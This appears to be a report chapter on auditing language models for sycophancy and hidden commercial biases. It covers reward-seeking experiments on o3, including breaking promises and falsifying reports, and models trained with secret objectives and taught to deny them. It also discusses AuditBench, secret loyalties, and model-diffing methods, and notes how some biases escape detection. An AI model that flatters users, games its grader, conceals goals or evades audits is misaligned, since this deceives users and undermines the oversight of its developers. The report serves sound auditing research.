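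OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond to the inquiry "constructively". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied to the October lawsuits by listing parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, none of which concerns how it rewards its models.

### Testing for sycophancy from outside

Users could see with only black-box access that GPT-4o had changed, but they could not have worked out why. A new system prompt, different example answers or the memory feature could each have produced similar flattery. The role of the thumbs ratings became public because OpenAI, under pressure, described its training. Willison had heard from several journalists who were looking into the story. A subtler change, such as a lean of two percentage points towards one airline, would not have drawn that attention.

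A good test of sycophancy changes something that should not affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes with it.

| What the tester changes | What a sycophantic model does |
|---|---|
| Whether the user or a stranger wrote an essay | Gives the user's essay a higher mark |
| Which side of a quarrel describes it | Takes the side of whoever is asking |
| Whether the user objects to a correct answer | Withdraws the answer without a new argument |
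| The political views the user mentions | Shifts its opinion towards the user's |

The quarrel test has a built-in baseline, so the tester doesn't need to know who was right. Suppose a tester collects 100 quarrels and gives each one to the model twice, with the same facts, once from each side. The model agrees with the first person in 85 quarrels when that person asks, and with the second person in 80 when they ask. A consistent model would agree with at most one person in each quarrel, so the two counts would add up to at most 100. Here they add up to 165, so the model must have agreed with both sides in at least 65 quarrels.

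Counts from ordinary conversations are harder to interpret. A *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, cited by PPC Land, found about ten times as many "yes" answers as "no" answers. But "yes" may have been the right answer to many of the questions, and people who choose to share their chats may not be typical users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, before the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. The researchers whose experiments Scientific American describes want behavioural audits to measure a model's sycophancy before the public can use it.

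Later models have improved, at least in the most serious situations. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. That October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, though responses were still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These comparisons are a poor guide to how the assistants of late 2026 would score on the tests in the table, because they cover safety more broadly than sycophancy and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

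None of these tests identifies the cause of the flattery. A tester has to track the model's behaviour during training to see what effect a reward had.

### Comparing stages of one training run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to study whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This inclination, which they call reward-seeking, is hard to observe because a model trying to please the grader and a model trying to do what its developer intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

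The model's written reasoning can help, but the model may act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. Earlier work at OpenAI had also found that, by the end of this training, the model's reasoning about oversight could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

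They did this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and meeting transcripts, that describe a fictional world. In one version of that world, the grader rewards code with single quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The choice makes no difference to how the code runs. The measure is the gap between the two copies:

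gap = R(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − R(grader wants double, leadership wants single)

R is the share of programs that mostly use single quotation marks. If the first copy uses them in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If both copies use them in 70% of programs because the model tends to use them anyway, the gap is zero. The documents have to give the grader and another party opposing preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, the model tended to assume that the others wanted the same.

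The researchers took four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning and set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Testing six pairs, three features of coding style and two directions required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed less. The growth was clear on only some of the tests.

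Another experiment used honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its task without that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
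|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty accounted for most of the gap. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that something changed during training, because the early and late checkpoints come from the same run and received the same documents. But it comes from only one run of one model, and the checkpoints had not gone through safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that customers used. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the percentages rose because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the rise.

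The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible. The result still raises doubts about using the method on a case like GPT-4o, where pleasing users was the suspected disposition. Users' ratings were also part of GPT-4o's reward, so pleasing the user and pleasing the grader largely coincided.

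Anyone can apply the document method to an open-weight model, as Højmark and colleagues did with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But measuring how a disposition grew during training requires fine-tuning the intermediate checkpoints, which companies rarely release. OpenAI's own staff did most of the training for the o3 experiments. Successive public models are a poor substitute because too much else changes between them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account for OpenAI's alignment blog, recommends auditing checkpoints during training.

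With that access, an auditor could write documents in which the grader rewards recommending a partner's flights but users want the cheapest ones. A gap that grew over training would mean the model had become more willing to recommend the partner's flights if it believed this was rewarded, but would not show that the company had rewarded it.

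## Blind audits of models with a planted objective

An auditor who questions a commercial model and finds no bias cannot tell whether the model has none or the audit missed it. To measure how often audits fail, researchers plant a behaviour in a test model, keep it secret from the auditors, and count how often the auditors find it.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach for hidden objectives in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave one model a secret objective and asked four teams, who knew nothing about the model's training, to identify the objective.

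The planted objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that predict how people would rate an answer. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained the test model on documents presenting these errors as real research findings, then trained it to exploit them. It learned to put chocolate in unsuitable recipes, recommend films nobody had asked about and urge people to vote. The researchers also trained it not to admit why it did these things.

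This objective isn't commercial, but it resembles the GPT-4o case because the model serves whatever scores its answers instead of the user. A model rewarded for sales might also develop many small habits with a single cause, such as suggesting hotels unprompted, leaving out baggage fees and praising a partner's loyalty card. An auditor could notice every one of these habits without realising that they share a cause.

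Three of the four teams found the planted objective. Those three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers.

Searching the training data helped because the invented research was in it. A semantic search finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, so a team puzzled by the chocolate could search for texts about odd recipes and find the documents on reward models. Teams also used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject, such as cooking or elections.

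Some unusual prompts also worked. When the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own answer, 1.2% of the messages revealed something about the reward-model errors. When it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of the continuations did. At those rates, an auditor needs about 250 user messages or 25 third-person texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing result, and must then recognise it among the others.

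The game is good evidence that deep access helps, but it involved only one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear which helped more. This matters for commercial audits because some companies publish their weights but very few publish their training data.

A game with human teams is also hard to repeat, since the players know the answer afterwards. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with investigator agents, language models that question another model to find hidden behaviour. The researchers also found that the most useful tools included semantic search and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings.

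### A public copy of the test model

Anthropic did not release its original test model. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta publishes, and released the result with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The model also learned to exploit five of the invented errors that they had left out of the later training, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

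Once the researchers had trained the copy not to admit its objective, the unusual prompts that had sometimes worked on the original almost never worked on the copy. Automated questioning over several turns also produced almost no admissions, even when the questioner was told what the objective was. A prompt's success on one test model is therefore a poor guide to its success on another, even when both have the same objective.

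A sparse autoencoder gave a more promising result. One feature was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films, told users to vote or put a country's population in brackets. It was also active on the training documents about reward models, which suggests that the model had linked these habits internally. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, the same feature responds to chemistry and technology, so its usual label would not have revealed the objective. They did not run a new game, and say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team.

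### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

A method that works on one planted objective may fail on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) provides 56 test models that between them have 14 planted behaviours. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Several of the behaviours resemble what a company might encourage for commercial reasons, but none is a preference for a product. Other researchers have planted a preference for a soft drink brand.

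| Planted behaviour | What the model does | Commercial counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Summarises information in ways that promote itself | Favouring the provider's own products |
| Flattery | Always flatters the user, within plausible limits | Training on user approval |
| Emotional bonding | Steers conversations so that the user becomes attached | Training for return visits |
| Deference | Agrees with users who are wrong | Training on user approval |
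| Contextual optimism | Gives only positive feedback to researchers from one company | Treating one group of customers differently |
| Secret loyalty | Subtly favours one country's interests in policy discussions | Favouring a paying partner |

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 example conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then trained all 56 models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker form of this training on half of them and a stronger form on the other half. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary for Anthropic's research blog, before this training, models trained on example conversations admitted their behaviour in about 9% of tests and models trained on documents in about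 51%. The stronger training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its instructions include the fact that PRISM-4 has a planted behaviour, but not which one. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold multi-turn conversations. It keeps a log, forms hypotheses and compares answers with and without a suspected trigger. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it has to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares these with the true behaviour and counts the run as a success if any guess describes it correctly.

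Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set. Besides ordinary chat, the agent could have one of three tools for unusual prompts. These let it choose the opening words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue plain text outside any conversation. Each of these tools also came in a batch version, in which another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent received all the results.

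Another option was Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, which turns short written scenarios into conversations of up to 15 turns. The researchers ran its 106 standard scenarios three times on each test model. A judge scored the conversations for how concerning and how bizarre they were, and the agent received summaries of the top 50.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
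|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the three unusual kinds of prompt, written by the agent itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Batches of replies with chosen opening words | 51.6% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of plain-text continuations | 58.0% |

The best black-box tool, plain-text continuation, worked far better on models trained on documents than on models trained on examples. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with weaker training against admissions, and in 82.6% on those with stronger training. The overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of about 31% on the example-trained models. The gap probably arises because a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's faults will often write something similar when it continues a plain text. A company that trains a model to sell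 doesn't need to write such documents. It is more likely to use example answers or a reward, so 31% is probably the more relevant figure.

The hardest models to audit were those trained on examples and given the stronger training against admissions. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The averages also combine behaviours that the agent nearly always found with others that it nearly always missed. With ordinary chat, it found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one of the models that opposed AI regulation it succeeded in only 1 of 16. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, 16 runs would have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.645¹⁶) of finding the behaviour at least once, but repeating an audit adds very little if the agent keeps looking in the wrong place.

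### The behaviours that look commercial

The agent needed only ordinary chat to reliably find self-promotion, flattery and emotional bonding. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the models displayed these behaviours in nearly every answer, so their refusal to admit them made little difference. An assistant that praised its maker's products in every conversation would probably be just as easy to catch.

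Deference was much harder to find. Auditors found it in 17 of 64 runs (27%) with ordinary chat and in 41 (64%) with Petri summaries. The model's answers look normal until a user makes a mistake, and Petri's longer conversations give users more chances to make one. Petri would therefore have been the better choice for an auditor investigating sycophancy, even though it lowered the average success rate. Its standard scenarios mostly give the model chances to commit serious sabotage. An auditor checking whether a model tries to sell things could write new scenarios, such as one in which a customer with little money asks for a cheap flight. The auditor would also have to change how Petri ranks conversations, because a polite recommendation of the more expensive airline is neither bizarre nor obviously concerning.

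Contextual optimism appears under a condition that an auditor might never think to try. The agent rarely found it through ordinary chat, but with batches of messages that the model wrote as if it were the user, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Many of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies. If a company had trained an assistant to promote expensive hotels only to people planning a honeymoon, the same method might produce unusually many imaginary users who were planning one. The method works only where the model can write the user's side of the conversation, which ordinary chat apps do not allow.

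### What the white-box tools added

The agent also tried five tools that use the model's activations. The first was a sparse autoencoder. The second, the logit lens, shows which next words the model ranks highest partway through its computation. The third, an activation oracle, is another model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. The last two add fixed numbers to the activations to steer the answers, one towards honesty and the other towards the kind of answer that follows a confessional opening.

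These white-box tools helped most on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against admitting their behaviour. On those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate of all the tools, at 22.3% overall. The activation oracle and the other steering tool did best, each beating ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

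White-box access can help an auditing agent find planted opposition to AI regulation. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It found it in 8 runs with the sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features about AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two batch prompting tools, which gave it no view of the activations.

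White-box tools look much less useful in these results than in the auditing game, but the two findings are compatible. The successful human teams also had the training data, which the AuditBench agent did not. They may also have used the sparse autoencoders better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. An agent built on one of the more capable models released since then might do better.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical, and that monitors Anthropic runs in production now build on such tools. Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that audits based only on answers and written reasoning will become less effective, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. However, it does not yet consider tools that read internal activity reliable enough to be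 a primary line of defence. An activation reading that suggests a commercial preference is therefore a reason to run a behavioural test, but is not enough to support an accusation.

### Why useful evidence can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether their output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check made little or no difference to the agent's success. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

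The agent never asked for plain-text continuations in two thirds of the runs where it could, even though this tool was useful. The batch version helped so much because it produced varied prompts without relying on the agent to keep trying.

Misleading evidence also diverted the agent from methods that worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. As a result, the agent's success on the animal welfare behaviour fell from 60 runs to 37. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

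At other times, the agent had good evidence and misread it. One planted behaviour made the model more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. An auditor checking for commercial aims might similarly notice that an assistant keeps mentioning a partner's hotels, but attribute this to the hotels' fame.

### Ten guesses and the missing false alarm rate

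The scoring rule makes the agent look more accurate than it is, because a run counts as a success if one guess is correct, however many others are wrong. If every run with the best tool submitted ten guesses, and each successful run contained exactly one correct guess, only 5.8% of the guesses would be right. An auditor could reasonably use ten such guesses as a shortlist for further testing, but a company that received them as accusations could dismiss them all.

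The rule also rewards guesses that fit many models. Suppose an agent did no investigating and always submitted the same list, which included self-promotion, flattery, emotional bonding and deference. If the judge accepted the wording, the agent would succeed on 4 of the 14 behaviours, or 29% of the models. The real agent did not do this, since it missed deference in most runs with ordinary chat. But a success rate means little unless it is known how often the agent would make the same guess about an unaffected model.

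AuditBench's success rates are detection rates only. All 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent knows this, so its false alarm rate can't be measured. The researchers could measure it by adding models without a planted behaviour and letting the agent answer that it had found nothing. For a commercial audit, the most useful figure would be how often the agent reports a sales bias in a model that has none.

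A smaller experiment at Anthropic did include unaffected models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two benign ones. This is encouraging, but two models are far too few to establish a low false alarm rate. An auditor with a false alarm rate of 78% would still clear both benign models about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

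In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody was reviewing their answers. For each, they trained a matching control that always behaved well. They tried ten kinds of unusual prompt on all ten models. The prompts sometimes produced the bad behaviour, but about as often from the controls as from the affected models. An auditor who had tested only the affected models would have counted those answers as evidence of the planted behaviour.

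### Knowing whom to suspect

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that black-box audits of models with a narrow secret loyalty found nothing unless the auditor knew whom the loyalty served, and that detection stayed low even then. Auditors looking for commercial aims have an advantage, because the likely beneficiaries are often publicly known: the provider's own products, its announced partners and the brands in its ads.

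A simple calculation shows how much this knowledge is worth. Suppose a model chooses between pairs of equally good and equally well-known products, so a fair model would pick each one half the time. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a product that the model picks 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole audit. An auditor who tests many products has to demand stronger evidence for each, and the simplest way is to divide the 5% by the number of products. The number of independent answers per product is then:

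n = (z × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1²

Here z is the number of standard deviations the auditor requires between the observed and expected results. It rises as the permitted false alarm rate for each product falls.

| What the auditor knows | Products to test | z | Answers per product | Answers in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspected brand | 1 | 1.96 | about 194 | about 194 |
| A list of partners | 20 | 3.02 | about 370 | about 7,400 |
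| Nothing | 2,000 | 4.21 | about 635 | about 1.3 million |

Most of the difference comes from having to question the model about products it does not favour, and only a small part comes from the stricter standard. An auditor who suspects the right brand may still fail to confirm it, because the model may favour that brand only under conditions the auditor has not tried.

Kane and colleagues propose a method for an auditor who can name the behaviour but not the conditions. They fine-tune the suspect model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, while allowing only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the trainable numbers to change, typically between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. The measure is a ratio:

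R = behaviour score after training a fraction of the numbers / score after training all of them

A ratio near 1 means the restricted training was almost as effective as full training. The researchers tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly released model. A large automated search by others had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the numbers trainable, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

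An auditor could test for a hidden lean towards airline A by training one copy of the assistant on answers promoting A and another on answers promoting an equally well-known airline B. If the model learned to promote A much more easily than B, that would justify a closer look. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses behaviours. The auditor must also be able to fine-tune the model and control which parameters change. Some companies sell fine-tuning through an interface, but they would have to adapt it to allow such an audit.

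### How realistic the planted behaviours are

The test models differ from a commercially trained model in ways that could make detection easier or harder. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they planted each behaviour directly through narrow fine-tuning. Such training tends to leave a small, recognisable trace, which helps anyone comparing two versions of a model. A bias that develops over months of training on user ratings could be spread much more widely through the weights.

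The audited models were trained not to admit their faults. A company that made its model more flattering by accident would have no reason to do this, so direct questions might succeed more often than they did here. However, the model might be unable to report the habit. The document-trained models had read descriptions of their own faults, whereas a model that learned from ratings may never have seen its habit described, so its denial would be weak evidence that the habit is absent.

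The planted behaviours also vary in strength. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models displayed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model. They also released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, but when Kane and colleagues screened 13 of those, only seven clearly showed the stated behaviour. Emotional bonding was among the seven, but flattery and self-promotion were not. The original Qwen model may already flatter people enough to make the difference hard to see. A low detection rate on such a model could mean there was little to detect, so anyone reusing these models should first measure the behaviour in both the test model and the original.

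Planting a behaviour can also introduce unrelated faults. In an early version of AuditBench, some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked, almost all from models with the stronger training against admissions, and traced it to an error in the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had not noticed the fault, an agent could have learned to use it to recognise tampered models, even though it is unrelated to their hidden behaviour and a commercial model would not share it.

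Faults that arise in ordinary training avoid some of these problems. Examples include Qwen's false claims about running code and the tendency of Google's Gemma 3 27B to express distress over several turns of conversation, which Kane and colleagues could distinguish from the behaviour of two other developers' models. These faults are closer than planted ones to what an accidental commercial bias would look like. But researchers know about them only because earlier tests found them, so a set of such cases can't include a bias that every method has missed. Planting behaviours is still the only way to measure how many biases the methods miss.

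## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

An auditor who has both the original model and the suspect fine-tuned version can compare their weights, or give them the same text and compare their activations or logits. Researchers call this model diffing. It can reveal a behaviour that the auditor had not thought to test for. It also helps distinguish the effects of fine-tuning from those of fame, because a preference for well-known airlines that the model learned from the web should be present in both versions.

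### A trace in the activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a model fine-tuned on one subject carries a trace of it even while reading about something else. They gave both versions of a model the openings of 10,000 passages of general text. For each of the first five tokens, they recorded the activations halfway through the network and averaged the difference:

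δ(j) = average over all passages of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

Here h(j) is the list of activations at token j. The passages have little in common, so the effects of their subjects mostly cancel out, leaving a shift that occurs in the fine-tuned model whatever the text.

δ is a list of numbers, so an auditor can't use it until it is turned into words. A tool called Patchscope does this with a prompt in which the model repeats one word after another. The researchers replaced the last word with δ, and the model then output the words that δ most resembles. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it answered ordinary requests. This exaggerates the shift, and the answers start to resemble the training data.

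For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your return. A model trained only on advertisements for a partner's hotels would probably show similar traces of its training.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights.

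| Test models | What they had learned from |
|---|---|
| 20 | Invented documents stating false facts, for example about baking cakes |
| 6 | Bad medical or financial advice, or encouragement to take up extreme sports |
| 6 | A guessing game in which the model hides a secret word |
| 1 | Lists of numbers that made it fond of cats |

They then gave the word lists and steered answers to an investigator agent running on GPT-5, which had to describe what each model had been trained to do. A second model graded each description from 1 to 5. For comparison, another agent got only ordinary answers but could send ten times as many prompts.

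| What the agent had | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Both agents could question the original model, so the gain came from the activations and not just from having something to compare with. But the 91% is easy to misread because, for the false-fact models, a grade of 2 required only the general subject, such as cake baking. An auditor who found that a travel assistant had been trained on texts about travel would have learned nothing useful. The 30% is a better guide to how often the method recovers the kind of detail needed to support an accusation.

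The auditor may not have the version from immediately before the suspicious training. Minder and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with the pretrained base model as the original, so that the difference also included the training that had turned it into a chat assistant. The agent did about as well. This is useful for auditors, but the researchers also took it as a warning. If 40,000 documents about cake have a more detectable effect than all the chat training, the test models are probably much easier to interpret than a commercial one.

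### Ordinary text hides the trace

The trace appears to be a form of overfitting. When every training document is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cake in every context. Minder and colleagues checked this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the cake documents and the other fine-tuning texts. In two of the three models tested, it improved predictions of ordinary text, as would be expected if the model had overfitted.

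A constant bias toward the fine-tuning subject stops helping the model fit its training data once that data also covers other subjects. The researchers kept the same 40,000 false-fact documents and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text.

| False-fact documents to ordinary ones | False-fact share of the data | What happened to the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 100% | Clearly readable |
| 1 : 0.1 | 91% | Much weaker, and down to the level of an untrained model in Llama 3.2 1B |
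| 1 : 1 | 50% | No agent averaged a grade above 2 |
| 1 : 2 | 33% | Steered answers barely resembled the training data |

The number of false-fact documents never changed, so the effect came from their share of the data. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well as that share fell. The other two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, lost much less of what they had been taught. A company could therefore train a preference successfully and, without trying to hide it, leave almost nothing for this method to find.

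Minder and colleagues also examined models with broader training. General chat training left little or no trace. Adapting a model to a specialist field left a clearer trace, though weaker than that of narrow training, and they could partly interpret it with the method.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe a method that needs no activations. It compares the two models' logits instead. For a token v after a text x, the difference is:

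Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original

At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method picks out the K tokens with the largest Δ. It then counts how often each token was picked:

s(v) = number of positions at which v is among the K most raised tokens

The auditor receives the tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues suggest setting K to 100 and using the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.

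Suppose a company has fine-tuned a travel assistant to favour a fictional airline, Norvia. This small example has three contexts and five tokens, with K = 2. The numbers are values of Δ.

| Text so far | Norvia | hotel | butter | the | treaty | Two most raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe calls for | +2.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 | Norvia, butter |
| The king signed the | +2.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.3 | Norvia, hotel |
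| This update fixes a | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | Norvia, hotel |

Norvia scores 3, "hotel" 2 and "butter" 1. Norvia's score is suspicious because none of these texts is related to flying.

A rise of 2.5 in a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 12 relative to a token whose logit has not changed. If Norvia had a one in ten million chance of following "The recipe calls for", its chance is now about twelve in ten million. An auditor could read the model's recipes for years without noticing the change, but would see it immediately by comparing the two models' logits.

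Norvia's score means more when the auditor compares it with the scores of other airlines. Chance is the wrong standard, because tokens that reflect nothing in particular can also score far above it. At full size, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token picked at random would be among the top 100 in about 20 of the 30,000 contexts. If Norvia were among them in 3,600 contexts, or 12%, its score would be 180 times what chance predicts. But on one of the models that Kocher and colleagues tested, "for" was among the most raised tokens in 7.7% of contexts and "to" in 7.5%, though neither reflected anything in particular. "Chocolate", which did reflect a planted behaviour, reached 12.5%.

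Counting how often a token's logit rises at all would be a poorer test. In a model trained on false facts about cake, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied", which has no obvious connection with cake, also rose in 20,179 of them.

### Separating several changes

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model more than one thing, and a single list of tokens mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that others use to sort documents by topic. They put the differences in a large table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token. They keep only the most raised tokens in each row and set everything else to zero. The algorithm then looks for two smaller tables with no negative numbers whose product is close to the original:

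M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, which is a group of weighted tokens. W gives the strength of each topic in each context.

Suppose the travel assistant has also learned to apologise more. One topic might give "Norvia" a weight of 2 and "hotel" a weight of 1, and the other might give "sorry" 2 and "unfortunately" 1. A context about a journey contains the first topic at strength 1 and the second at 0.2, so its row in M should be close to 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. In a letter of complaint, the strengths might be reversed. The algorithm's only input is the rows, and it recovers the topics because the values for "Norvia" and "hotel" rise and fall together from row to row.

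Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned false facts about baking and comments in computer code. They asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another was mostly about code but included "Cake". A third contained word fragments in capitals, probably because the training documents had headings in capitals. The other two grouped tokens by their endings, or by spacing and capital letters. An auditor who didn't know what had been planted would have had to work out which topics were worth investigating.

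### How much Diff Mining finds

Diff Mining worked better than the activation method on models trained with diluted data. Kocher and colleagues tested both on versions of the cake model, at ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and the agent that used them scored higher. However, all these versions came from one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and one set of false facts. Kocher and colleagues also tested the activation method without Patchscope, which Minder and colleagues had found to be the better of their two ways of turning activations into words.

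A harder test used the public copy of Anthropic's auditing-game model, with its 52 invented reward-model errors. Unusual prompts had almost never worked on this copy. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the errors, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The token raised most was "AI", a possible clue to what the errors have in common.

That is a good result for a method that asks the model no questions, but Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the planted errors when they matched the tokens to them. An auditor without the list would have seen "chocolate", "aluminum", "Hindi" and "population" among many ordinary words and had to guess what linked them. The tokens also identify the subject of a behaviour but not its direction. "Kotlin" appeared because the model had learned that reward models penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code. Similarly,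 an airline's name might appear because the model was trained to recommend the airline, to criticise it, or to avoid the subject.

The auditor's choice of texts also affects what the comparison reveals. With multilingual text, colour words appeared, which matched an error about answers in Spanish. With school maths problems, "odds" appeared, which matched an error about how to write probabilities. An auditor looking for commercial aims should therefore add shopping questions and travel forums to the general web text, since a preference that the model shows only to customers may not appear with text on unrelated subjects.

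Brand names pose a further difficulty because a model often splits an unfamiliar name into several tokens. If "Norvia" were split into "Nor" and "via", the auditor would see those tokens and perhaps other words that begin the same way. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, avoid this by using the difference in logits to generate whole passages, starting from a very vague opening and exaggerating the difference at each step. This recovered planted facts word for word, whereas the activation method gave only a vague description of the subject.

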